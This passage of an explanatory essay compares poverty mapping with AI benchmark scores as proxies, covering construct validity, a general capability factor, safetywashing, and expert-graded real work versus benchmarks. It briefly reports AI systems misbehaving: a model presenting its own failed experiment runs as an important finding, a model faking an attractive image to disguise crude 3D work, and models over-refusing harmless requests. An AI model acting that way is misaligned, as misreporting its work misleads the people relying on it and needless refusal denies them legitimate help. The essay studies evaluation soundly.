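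Prediction ranges have the same weakness. The 90% guarantee holds only if the places used for calibration don't differ systematically from the places where the map will be used. *Beyond Point Predictions* therefore recommends a small, recent survey in each region, repeated as conditions change.

For a programme evaluation, that survey should include both treated and comparison villages. Even a linear calibration from the right country and year can be wrong if the programme directly changes something the model detects, as the grants in Kenya changed roofs. Prediction-powered inference would avoid this problem because it measures the map's error separately in each group. If the wealth index has a standard deviation of 19 points and the map has an R² of 0.75, combining the map with a random survey of 100 villages in each group would estimate the effect with a standard error of about 1.4 points,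 compared with 2.7 from the surveys alone.

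## In what sense is an AI benchmark a proxy?

A benchmark score, like a night-light reading, is fairly cheap to collect and stands in for something that costs more to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes a common definition of a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric, which together represent a task or ability. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school maths problems. A model's score is the share of its short answers that exactly match the correct ones, and this score stands in for multi-step mathematical reasoning.

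The parts line up with those of poverty mapping:

| | Poverty mapping | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Things compared | Villages | AI models |
| Target | Household welfare | Useful work, medical safety or honesty |
| Proxy | Night lights | Benchmark score |
| Reference measure | Household survey | Direct trial on real work or with real users |
| Usual last step | Fit to the survey and test on held-out villages | Report the score |

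The last row shows the main difference. To treat benchmarks as Jean and colleagues treated night lights, a team would run a direct trial of a few dozen models, fit the results to the models' benchmark scores, and test the fit on models it had left out. Developers usually publish only the benchmark score and present it as if it were the result of a direct trial.

AI evaluators also start with a vaguer target. Branford and Kraft describe a scheme by Wallach and colleagues that moves from a loose concept to a precise definition, then to an instrument and then to measurements. For poverty, the precise definition might be consumption below $3.00 per person per day, and the instrument might be a questionnaire. People argue about that definition, but it is at least explicit. "Reasoning" and "honesty" often have no agreed definition, so it isn't obvious what a direct trial should measure.

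### Testing whether a benchmark measures the right thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They judge a test's construct validity from several kinds of evidence.

A benchmark has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the property it is meant to measure. Questions from a maths exam that bans calculators tend to have convenient numbers, so a model could do well on them and still fail at arithmetic with awkward numbers. A medical safety benchmark made only of exam questions would not test whether a model notices that a patient has left out a symptom.

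Convergent validity requires tests of the same property to agree, and discriminant validity requires tests of different properties to agree less. If two honesty tests correlate at 0.8 across models, that is encouraging when each correlates at only 0.3 with a maths test. If each correlates at 0.8 with the maths test too, they may just be measuring how capable the models are.

Tests can also agree because they share a flaw, as asset indices built from the same survey answers might. A shared flaw is less likely to produce criterion validity, which is agreement with a more direct measure of the property. Scoring a poverty map against a consumption survey tests criterion validity.

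### How often benchmark makers check

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, used keywords and a language model to narrow the list to 522, and had 29 experts review those. Here is what they found in the 445 papers that qualified:

| | Share of papers |
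|---|---|
| Defined the property being measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar properties | 35.2% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested. The 53.4% figure uses a lenient count, which includes teams that only argued that their design captured what users want. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

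These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, it suggests that most benchmark makers don't compare their results with anything closer to real use.

### Comparing 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested for convergence and discrimination directly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the property each was meant to measure. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four whose rankings seemed to depend on how models formatted their answers. They then calculated the correlation between model rankings for each pair of the remaining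 48 benchmarks.

Capability benchmarks for the same property agreed fairly consistently, but those for different properties often agreed just as well. A model's rank on reasoning tests predicts its rank on knowledge tests about as well as it predicts its rank on other reasoning tests. But two safety benchmarks for bias, or two for refusing harmful requests, often had a correlation near or below zero. Desai and colleagues caution that a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad, because a property like bias may have many unrelated parts.

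The team also looked at answers to individual questions, using a standard formula for the probability that model i answers question j correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − bⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and bⱼ is the question's difficulty. They fitted this to pairs of benchmarks twice, once with a single ability per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. If two benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict held-out answers better. These are the average gains in AUC:

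| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both for knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both for reasoning | 0.016 |
| One for knowledge, one for reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both for the same safety property (average) | 0.032 |
| One for refusal, one for over-refusal | 0.062 |

A knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark look no more different than two reasoning benchmarks do.

Models that are good at refusing harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. This probably explains the large gain of 0.062, because a single ability that raises both scores can't fit scores that move in opposite directions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers eight safety benchmarks and 134 models, places three safety benchmarks at one end of a single scale and an over-refusal benchmark at the other. The two kinds of benchmark may therefore mostly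 measure how readily a model refuses.

The scoring method matters too. Some benchmarks use another language model to grade free-form answers, while others use multiple choice or check for an exact match. In Desai and colleagues' analysis, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a property did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, seems to have the wrong label. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). It is often the only bias score that companies report when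 they release a model. A total score can't reveal this kind of problem, which is one reason *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing every answer.

### Models that are better at everything

Knowledge and reasoning scores may agree simply because some models are better than others at nearly everything, much as towns are richer than villages by nearly any measure. Let g be a model's general capability, and write its score on benchmark j as

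xⱼ = λⱼg + √(1 − λⱼ²) sⱼ

where sⱼ is whatever else affects the score and λⱼ is the correlation between the score and g. All the quantities have a standard deviation of 1. If the s terms are unrelated to g and to one another, the correlation between two benchmarks is λⱼλₖ. With both λs at 0.9, it is 0.81, even though the benchmarks have nothing in common except general capability.

If we compare only models of similar capability, so that the standard deviation of g is 0.3 instead of 1, the correlation falls to 0.28. Poverty maps are also less accurate within towns or within the countryside than across a whole country. A hospital choosing between five leading models faces much the same problem as a city government looking for its poorest neighbourhoods. A benchmark that separates strong models from weak ones may not help the hospital much.

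### Safety scores that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, raised this problem early on. Their title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They applied principal component analysis, the method behind the asset index, to 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks. The first component captured 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then measured its rank correlation with safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always means safer:

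| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −0.67 |

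A developer could raise the top three scores just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues class the negative correlations as low, and greater capability alone wouldn't improve those scores. But a correlation of −0.67 is still strong. Desai and colleagues ignore the sign when they test what a benchmark measures, which seems right for that question.

The choice of metric alone can turn a safety test into a capability test. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model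 gets a much better score. Across chat models, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy.

The 2026 work by Desai and colleagues supports the basic finding. It found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks for the same property. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models looked less safe.

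The newer work also makes it harder to treat "safety" as one property. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a single factor explains only 47% of the variation and fits poorly, while three factors explain 77%. The factor for TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer barely correlates (0.01) with how strictly models refuse. Subtracting general capability from a safety score would therefore not leave a measure of a single property.

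### How large is the general factor?

Several teams have looked for the factors behind capability scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 4,395 models' results on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, both used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, so these two studies aren't fully independent of each other.

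| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 26 | 12 | 71% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of what the tasks share |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 on, when models trained to reason at length arrived. But the 64% comes from only four models, and with four models and four benchmarks, random numbers would give the largest component a share of about 60% on average. The 64% is therefore weak evidence either way. Zhu's 79%, from a much larger set of models in July 2026, suggests that the general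 factor is still strong.

The largest factor partly reflects a model's size and age. Model size explained 47% of the variation in Kearns's largest factor, and release date explained 50% in Zhu's. When Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark, the largest factor's share of the common variation fell from about 75% to 60%. Some of that trend is real progress, which this adjustment also removes.

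Kearns tried to separate size from capability with a new statistical model in which size influences several capabilities and each capability influences scores along an S-shaped curve. The dominant factor disappeared, and the two largest factors explained 41% and 36% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for size. I doubt this, because a version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The curve, rather than the allowance for size, seems to have removed the dominant factor. In a separate check, adjusting every task for size lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48.

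The new model also predicted scores on held-out tasks with a lower average squared error than an older method (1.16 compared with 1.47), but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64). All the tasks came from one multiple-choice benchmark, so the study can't show whether tests of, say, honesty and mathematics measure different things.

Individual benchmarks can add information even when there is a strong general factor. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six explanations for how more than 4,000 models answered questions on six benchmarks. A single general ability predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.90. Adding a specific ability for each benchmark raised this to 0.95. Something besides general capability affects the answers on each benchmark, but it could be the question format rather than the property in the benchmark's name.

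Zhu tested whether four "economic" benchmarks, which are built to resemble paid professional work or tasks that use software tools, measure something distinct. After adjusting for release date, these benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Zhu then predicted each benchmark from the other eleven. Using three factors instead of one reduced squared error by only 0.037, with scores scaled to a variance of 1. The gain also appeared for the eight other benchmarks, and it reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees. So there is little evidence that the economic benchmarks measure a separate ability. They could still predict performance on useful work well if such work mostly needs general capability, but comparing benchmarks with one another can't show whether it does.

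### Dozens of related models

All these correlations rest on far fewer independent cases than the poverty results. For n independent cases and an observed correlation r, an approximate 95% interval is

tanh(atanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

If r is 0.50, the intervals are:

| Independent cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 26 (Ren and colleagues' chat models) | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| 31 (Desai and colleagues' model families) | 0.18 to 0.73 |
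| 53 (Desai and colleagues' models) | 0.27 to 0.68 |
| 19,669 (Yeh and colleagues' villages) | 0.49 to 0.51 |

The interval for villages is too narrow because neighbouring villages resemble each other. Intervals for AI models have the same problem, and they are based on far fewer cases. Desai and colleagues' 53 models belong to 31 families, and models in a family share much of their design and training, so the team resampled whole families when it calculated its intervals. Some of Zhu's 96 cases are also related, because they include the same model at different effort settings.

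Public leaderboards list thousands of models, but Hardy and colleagues point out that many are modified copies of a few originals. Some have had a little extra training, some are blends of existing models, and some are compressed versions. By Kearns's account, Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from one leaderboard and kept only 591, mainly to remove near-duplicates. Even a model family that looks new may have been trained on much the same internet text as its competitors. If a future model is built differently, a correlation found among today's models may not hold for it, just as a wealth model fitted in one country can fail in another.

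### Narrow claims

A benchmark needs to measure something distinct from general capability only if someone claims that it does. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, although some models may have seen the questions in training. They are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

Unlike the brightness of night lights, which is never part of household welfare, a benchmark can be a sample of the work that someone wants done. Suppose a company wants a model to turn staff questions into database queries. It draws 1,000 past questions at random, and a model gets 80% right. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.3 percentage points, so the company can expect the model to get about 77% to 83% of similar questions right. This estimate holds even though the score also tracks general capability, as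 it should if more capable models write better queries.

The estimate stops being reliable if staff start asking different kinds of questions or if the scoring misses errors that matter to them. The 80% is also weak evidence of whether the model would make a good data analyst, because an analyst must decide which questions to ask and notice when the data are wrong.

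## How do AI benchmark scores compare with direct tests of the property of interest?

A few teams have tested the same AI models both on a benchmark and on something closer to the work people want done. In these studies, benchmarks mostly rank clearly stronger models above weaker ones. But benchmark scores can overstate by a factor of two or more how much of the work a model can finish, and they can fail to show large differences between the leading models. Nearly all of this evidence comes from software and office work, where an expert can judge whether the result is acceptable.

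### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems that people reported in 12 open-source software projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model gets a description of each problem and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). A program then runs two sets of tests on the patched code. One set failed on the original code and should now pass, and the other passed before and should still pass. The benchmark score is the share of problems for which the patch passes both sets.

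The people who maintain a software project also want code that is readable, follows the project's conventions and won't cause trouble later, and they check for this before they accept a patch. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the maintainers' standard with the benchmark's. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, hired four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches for 95 of the problems. Five models had written the patches, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

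Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, the models passed the automated tests on about 56% of the problems. The adjusted rate at which maintainers accepted their patches was a little over 30%, or 24 percentage points lower. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

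That "half" depends a lot on the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches and has a standard error of about 7 points. METR's confidence intervals leave this uncertainty out. With a true rate of 54%, about 69% of the passing patches would be good enough, and with a true rate of 82%, about 46% would be. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept bad ones with probability f, then

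share good enough = (share accepted − f) / (0.68 − f)

The maintainers accepted about 37% of the passing patches, so the share that is good enough is 55% if f is 0 and 47% if f is 0.1. The maintainers' standard is still not close to the automated one after any of these corrections.

The models were at a disadvantage because each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The models also had an advantage, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook the lack of new tests, though they would usually expect a programmer to write them.

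The tests were also poor at distinguishing models with similar scores. GPT-5 passed them on 61 of the 95 problems, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 4 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But METR found that GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality, which the tests don't check. Most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was also in code quality, so the benchmark score hardly reflected it.

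It isn't clear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates (standard error 5.5). The difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) if METR includes only models that were the best available at release. In one of the three projects, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can reject a patch that solves the problem in another way. Epoch AI estimates that between 5% and 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. To measure the effect, METR showed maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for one of those problems, or 3.7%. If that rate held for all the failed attempts, correcting the errors would add less than 2 points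 to the models' average score. With only 27 problems, though, the true rate could be as high as 19%, which would add about 8 points.

A software company may care more about whether AI makes its programmers faster. METR found in early 2025 that using AI slowed open-source developers down, when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Part of the slowdown might come from patches that pass the tests but that maintainers would reject, because someone has to find and fix their faults. The models in both studies are now more than a year old, so neither result is a good guide to how much today's models help.

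### Freelance projects judged by people

Another approach is to build the benchmark from paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, including 3D models, architectural plans, advertisements and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the job, and a professional's finished work. The median time to complete a project was 11.5 hours and the mean was 28.9 hours. The median cost was $200 and the mean was $633.

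An AI agent (a model that works through many steps on its own using software tools) gets the brief and files. Trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is acceptable and satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Less than eight months later, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. With 240 projects, the sampling error on that last figure is about 6 points either way, much smaller than the rise.

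Part of the early rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from a better setup for the agents rather than from progress in the models. For the tests of Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the money ran out. These changes make the test more like the way companies use AI.

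The index is much closer to the target than a set of exam questions, because every project is a piece of work that a professional did. However, 41.3% isn't the share of remote work that AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues began with Upwork's 64 categories of work and ruled out 21 of them, and the final projects cover 23. They excluded:

- physical work, such as local photography
- work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking
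- work that evaluators can't easily judge in a web browser, such as back-end programming
- projects that require dealing with other people

The last exclusion probably matters most, because a client's first message is often vague, and a good freelancer asks questions, shows a draft and revises it. In the index, the freelancer who already finished the job supplied the brief, and the team checked that it contained everything needed. The freelancers also chose which of their old projects to sell, so the projects aren't a random sample even within the categories they cover.

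The choice of score matters too. The best agent in 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects in the index. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, reports that this agent earned $1,720 out of a total of about $144,000, or 1.2%. The share by value is lower because the projects the agent finished were cheaper than average.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. That sounds reassuring, but it may mean very little when nearly every project fails. If two evaluators each accepted a random 2.5% of projects without looking at them, they would agree on

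0.975² + 0.025² = 0.951

or 95% of projects. Agreement on the projects that at least one evaluator accepted would be more informative. This problem should shrink as scores rise, because two people accepting a random 41% of projects would agree only about half the time.

The Center for AI Safety also found that success rates on the index's freelance projects didn't fall as the projects took people longer. Models could finish some art and coding that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A popular way to summarise AI progress is to report the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. This works fairly well for coding, where longer tasks tend to be harder for AI, but a task-length score based on coding would be a poor guide to which freelance jobs a model could do.

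### Office work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. It has also tested models on its own staff's work, so it has both the proxy and a more direct measure.

In the October 2026 round, six models each tried 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that each model got about the same background information as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt per task and no help. The score was the share of items it met on a list of things that Epoch expects from its staff. A November round tested newer models, as Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes. Here are the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI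 in each round:

| Round | Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Average score on Epoch's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | About equal to GPT-6.2 Astra | 82% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | About equal to Fable 5.2 | 65% |

In October the index was a good guide, since two models with similar index scores did equally well on the work. In November two models again had similar index scores, but one scored 17 points higher on the work. Anyone choosing between them by the index alone could easily have picked the worse one for Epoch's purposes.

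I would treat the 17-point gap as a rough estimate. Suppose the difference between two models' scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. Over 11 tasks, the average difference would have a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points, so a gap of 17 would be a little more than two standard errors. The gap is probably real, but its size could be quite different on another set of tasks.

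An overall index can hide such gaps because it averages over different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports separate scores for maths and software. In an earlier version of the index, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software alone Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Astra's overall lead came partly from a record 170 in maths, which is of little use to a company that needs its website fixed.

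The index agrees better with the freelance projects for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Both scored 169 on the index in October and about 21% on the Remote Labor Index in Anthropic's November results. One matching pair is weak evidence, but it shows that benchmark scores don't always mislead.

### Partly finished work

No model in the November round met Epoch's standard for its employees, even though Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why a fairly high score can still mean failure. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Much of the experiment might have been fine, but this mistake made it unpublishable.

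A simple calculation shows how far apart the two kinds of score can be. Suppose a task has ten requirements, a model meets each one with the same probability, and success on one is unrelated to success on the others:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average score | Tasks with all ten requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 65% | 1% |
| 0.82 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% |

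The last column is probably too low for a given average, because real requirements are related, and a model that misunderstands a task will fail several at once. But the pattern helps explain how models can improve for a long time on a benchmark that gives partial credit before anyone can hand them a whole task. After that, a small further improvement could let a company automate many tasks at once.

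Epoch also changes its list of tasks as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This is sensible for finding out what models still can't do. But if a team removes each task once models can do it, the remaining tasks can't show how much of the job AI has taken over. Similarly, a household survey couldn't measure how much poverty had fallen if surveyors stopped visiting villages once they became rich.

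A benchmark score from one attempt at each task also doesn't measure how consistently a model succeeds. Suppose two models both score 90%. One always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth, while the other has a 90% chance of succeeding at any task on each attempt. If a company runs each task eight times, the first model will succeed every time on 90% of the tasks, but the second will do so on only about 43% (0.9⁸). Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, ran most models eight times on the same set of business tasks for this kind of reason.

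Roig also found that rankings on standard benchmarks were a poor guide to rankings on these tasks, which involve files, spreadsheets and databases. Newer Llama and Qwen models sometimes did worse than older ones. But the business tasks are also an automated benchmark, built by a company that sells AI software to businesses. When two benchmarks disagree, at least one is a poor guide to the target, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

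### Simulated customers

Many AI agents have to deal with people, and hiring people for every test is expensive, so benchmark makers often use another language model to play the customer. This adds a second proxy, because the score now also depends on how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a direct test by Seshadri and colleagues, who ran the shopping tasks from τ-Bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria in place of the simulated customers. In the simulations, the agents' success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulations underestimated the agents' performance on difficult tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

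Agents succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the simulations also predicted success rates less accurately for the first group. So a company could test an agent on simulated customers, get a good score and not notice that the agent serves some real customers badly. A poverty map can likewise score well nationally but have large errors for the urban poor.

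Benchmark tasks can be faulty. Caban cites a review that found flawed tasks in seven of ten agent benchmarks. In one, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks, presumably because the right outcome was often to leave the booking unchanged.

Caban proposes that such errors multiply. If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the validity of the tasks, the simulated users and the grading, then

total validity ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

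With losses of 30%, 20% and 25%, the limit is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.42. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, not a theorem, and it shouldn't be used as a real upper limit. The result depends on how the errors at each step are related, as it does when a wealth map is correlated with assets and assets are correlated with consumption. For example, a grader that is too strict could partly offset tasks that are too easy. But a benchmark can have a serious fault at any step, as the formula implies, so checking only the grading isn't enough.

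Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents gave no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate known problems, so the share in the whole field could be lower. But the calculation for the Remote Labor Index shows why the omission matters.

### A survey for AI

The equivalent of a household survey for AI would be to give it a random sample of the tasks that people want done and have experts grade the results. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* similarly proposes choosing real tasks that people do regularly and keeping check on how well AI does them.

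An accounting firm, for example, could draw 200 of a month's requests at random, have an agent attempt them, and ask its accountants to judge each result as they would a colleague's. As with the sample of database questions, the share they accept would estimate how much of the work the agent can do, here to within about 7 percentage points. The sample would include vague requests, dull ones and ones that need a phone call to the client, in roughly the proportions in which they arrive. Benchmark makers tend to remove these kinds of task.

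None of the three studies in this section drew a random sample of the work to which people might apply the results. METR's patches came from the three projects whose maintainers agreed to take part, although the models' test scores on those projects were close to their scores on the whole benchmark. The freelance projects came from people willing to sell old work, and Epoch's staff chose their own tasks. All three studies did use expert judgement, which is a large improvement on automated scores.

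Expert grading is slow and costly, so it would help if a cheap automated grader could do most of it. The Center for AI Safety tried this with the Remote Labor Index. It built an AI judge that opens the finished work in the relevant software and decides whether a client would accept it. People had accepted 3.3% of the work of four earlier models, and the team adjusted the judge's strictness until its overall rate was about the same. Then it applied the judge to two newer models:

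| | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, used to adjust the judge | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models well (its rank correlation with the human grades was 0.90), but it overestimated the new models' success rates by a factor of two to three. Similarly, a wealth model used in a new country can rank villages correctly but misestimate how wealthy they are.

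One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how the judge could go wrong. The client wanted an accurate picture of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 produced a crude, misshapen 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. A grader has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at using 3D modeling software. The judge therefore tends to fail on the same kinds of task as the agents it grades. As agents get better at making work look finished, a judge that stays the same may become less accurate.

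OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with GDPval, its test of professional tasks. Its automated grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another, and OpenAI doesn't treat the grader as a full replacement for experts.

A better method is to have people grade a random part of the new model's own work and use those grades to correct the judge, as prediction-powered inference does for poverty maps. But the published figures suggest that the simplest version would make things worse here. Of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, people accepted 15 and the judge accepted 43. Suppose the 43 include all 15, which is the best case for the judge. It is then wrong about 28 projects. If people graded a random 60 of the 240, the estimated success rate would have these standard errors:

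| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Use the 60 human grades and ignore the judge | 2.7 points |
| Subtract the judge's average error from its overall rate | 3.6 points |
| Do the same, but give the judge's verdicts a weight of 0.35 | 2.3 points |

Subtracting the full error removes the bias but adds noise, because the judge's mistakes vary more from project to project than the human grades do. Giving the judge's verdicts a smaller weight makes them mildly useful. This weight is the covariance between the verdicts and the human grades, divided by the variance of the verdicts. The team would have to estimate it from the 60 projects, which would reduce the benefit a little.

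Even in the best case, this judge would save only a modest amount of human grading. A judge that made half as many mistakes would save much more. With either judge, people would need to grade a new random sample for each important new model, because a correction that worked for the four earlier models failed for the next two.

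## What changes when people or models are rewarded for the proxy?

When Jean and colleagues trained a model on night lights, no village in Uganda put up extra lamps or changed its roofs to influence the result. The villagers had nothing to gain from the model and almost certainly didn't know about it. AI developers, their customers and their investors all know the benchmark scores. A developer can choose what to train a model on, and which model to release, with the score in mind. This is the biggest difference between the two cases, and it means a benchmark that used to track useful work may stop doing so.

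The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. A developer who picks the best of many noisy scores will get one that is partly luck, even if nobody tries to cheat. A developer can also deliberately raise the score in ways that don't improve the target. Testing the model on new questions of the same kind will reveal the luck, but may not detect that a score was raised this way.

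### The best of many equal models

Suppose a developer builds several versions of a model, and each would get 70% of all possible questions of some kind right. The benchmark has 200 questions, so chance gives each version's score a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. If the versions' errors are unrelated and the developer reports only the highest score, it will on average be:

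| Versions tested | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 71.8% |
| 10 | 75.0% |
| 27 | 76.5% |
| 100 | 78.1% |

No version is better than any other. If the developer tested the winner on 200 new questions, its expected score would be 70% again.

Real versions differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If true ability has a variance of τ² across versions and the noise has a variance of σ², and both follow bell curves, the genuine share is on average

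τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With a standard deviation of 3.2 points for each, the highest-scoring of ten versions would score about 7 points above the average version but be only 3.5 points better. It is therefore still sensible to choose a model by a noisy score, but it is a mistake to report the same score afterwards as a measure of how good the model is. Poverty researchers face this problem when they try many network designs, which is why Yeh and colleagues chose their settings on one group of countries and tested on another.

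### Private tests on a public leaderboard

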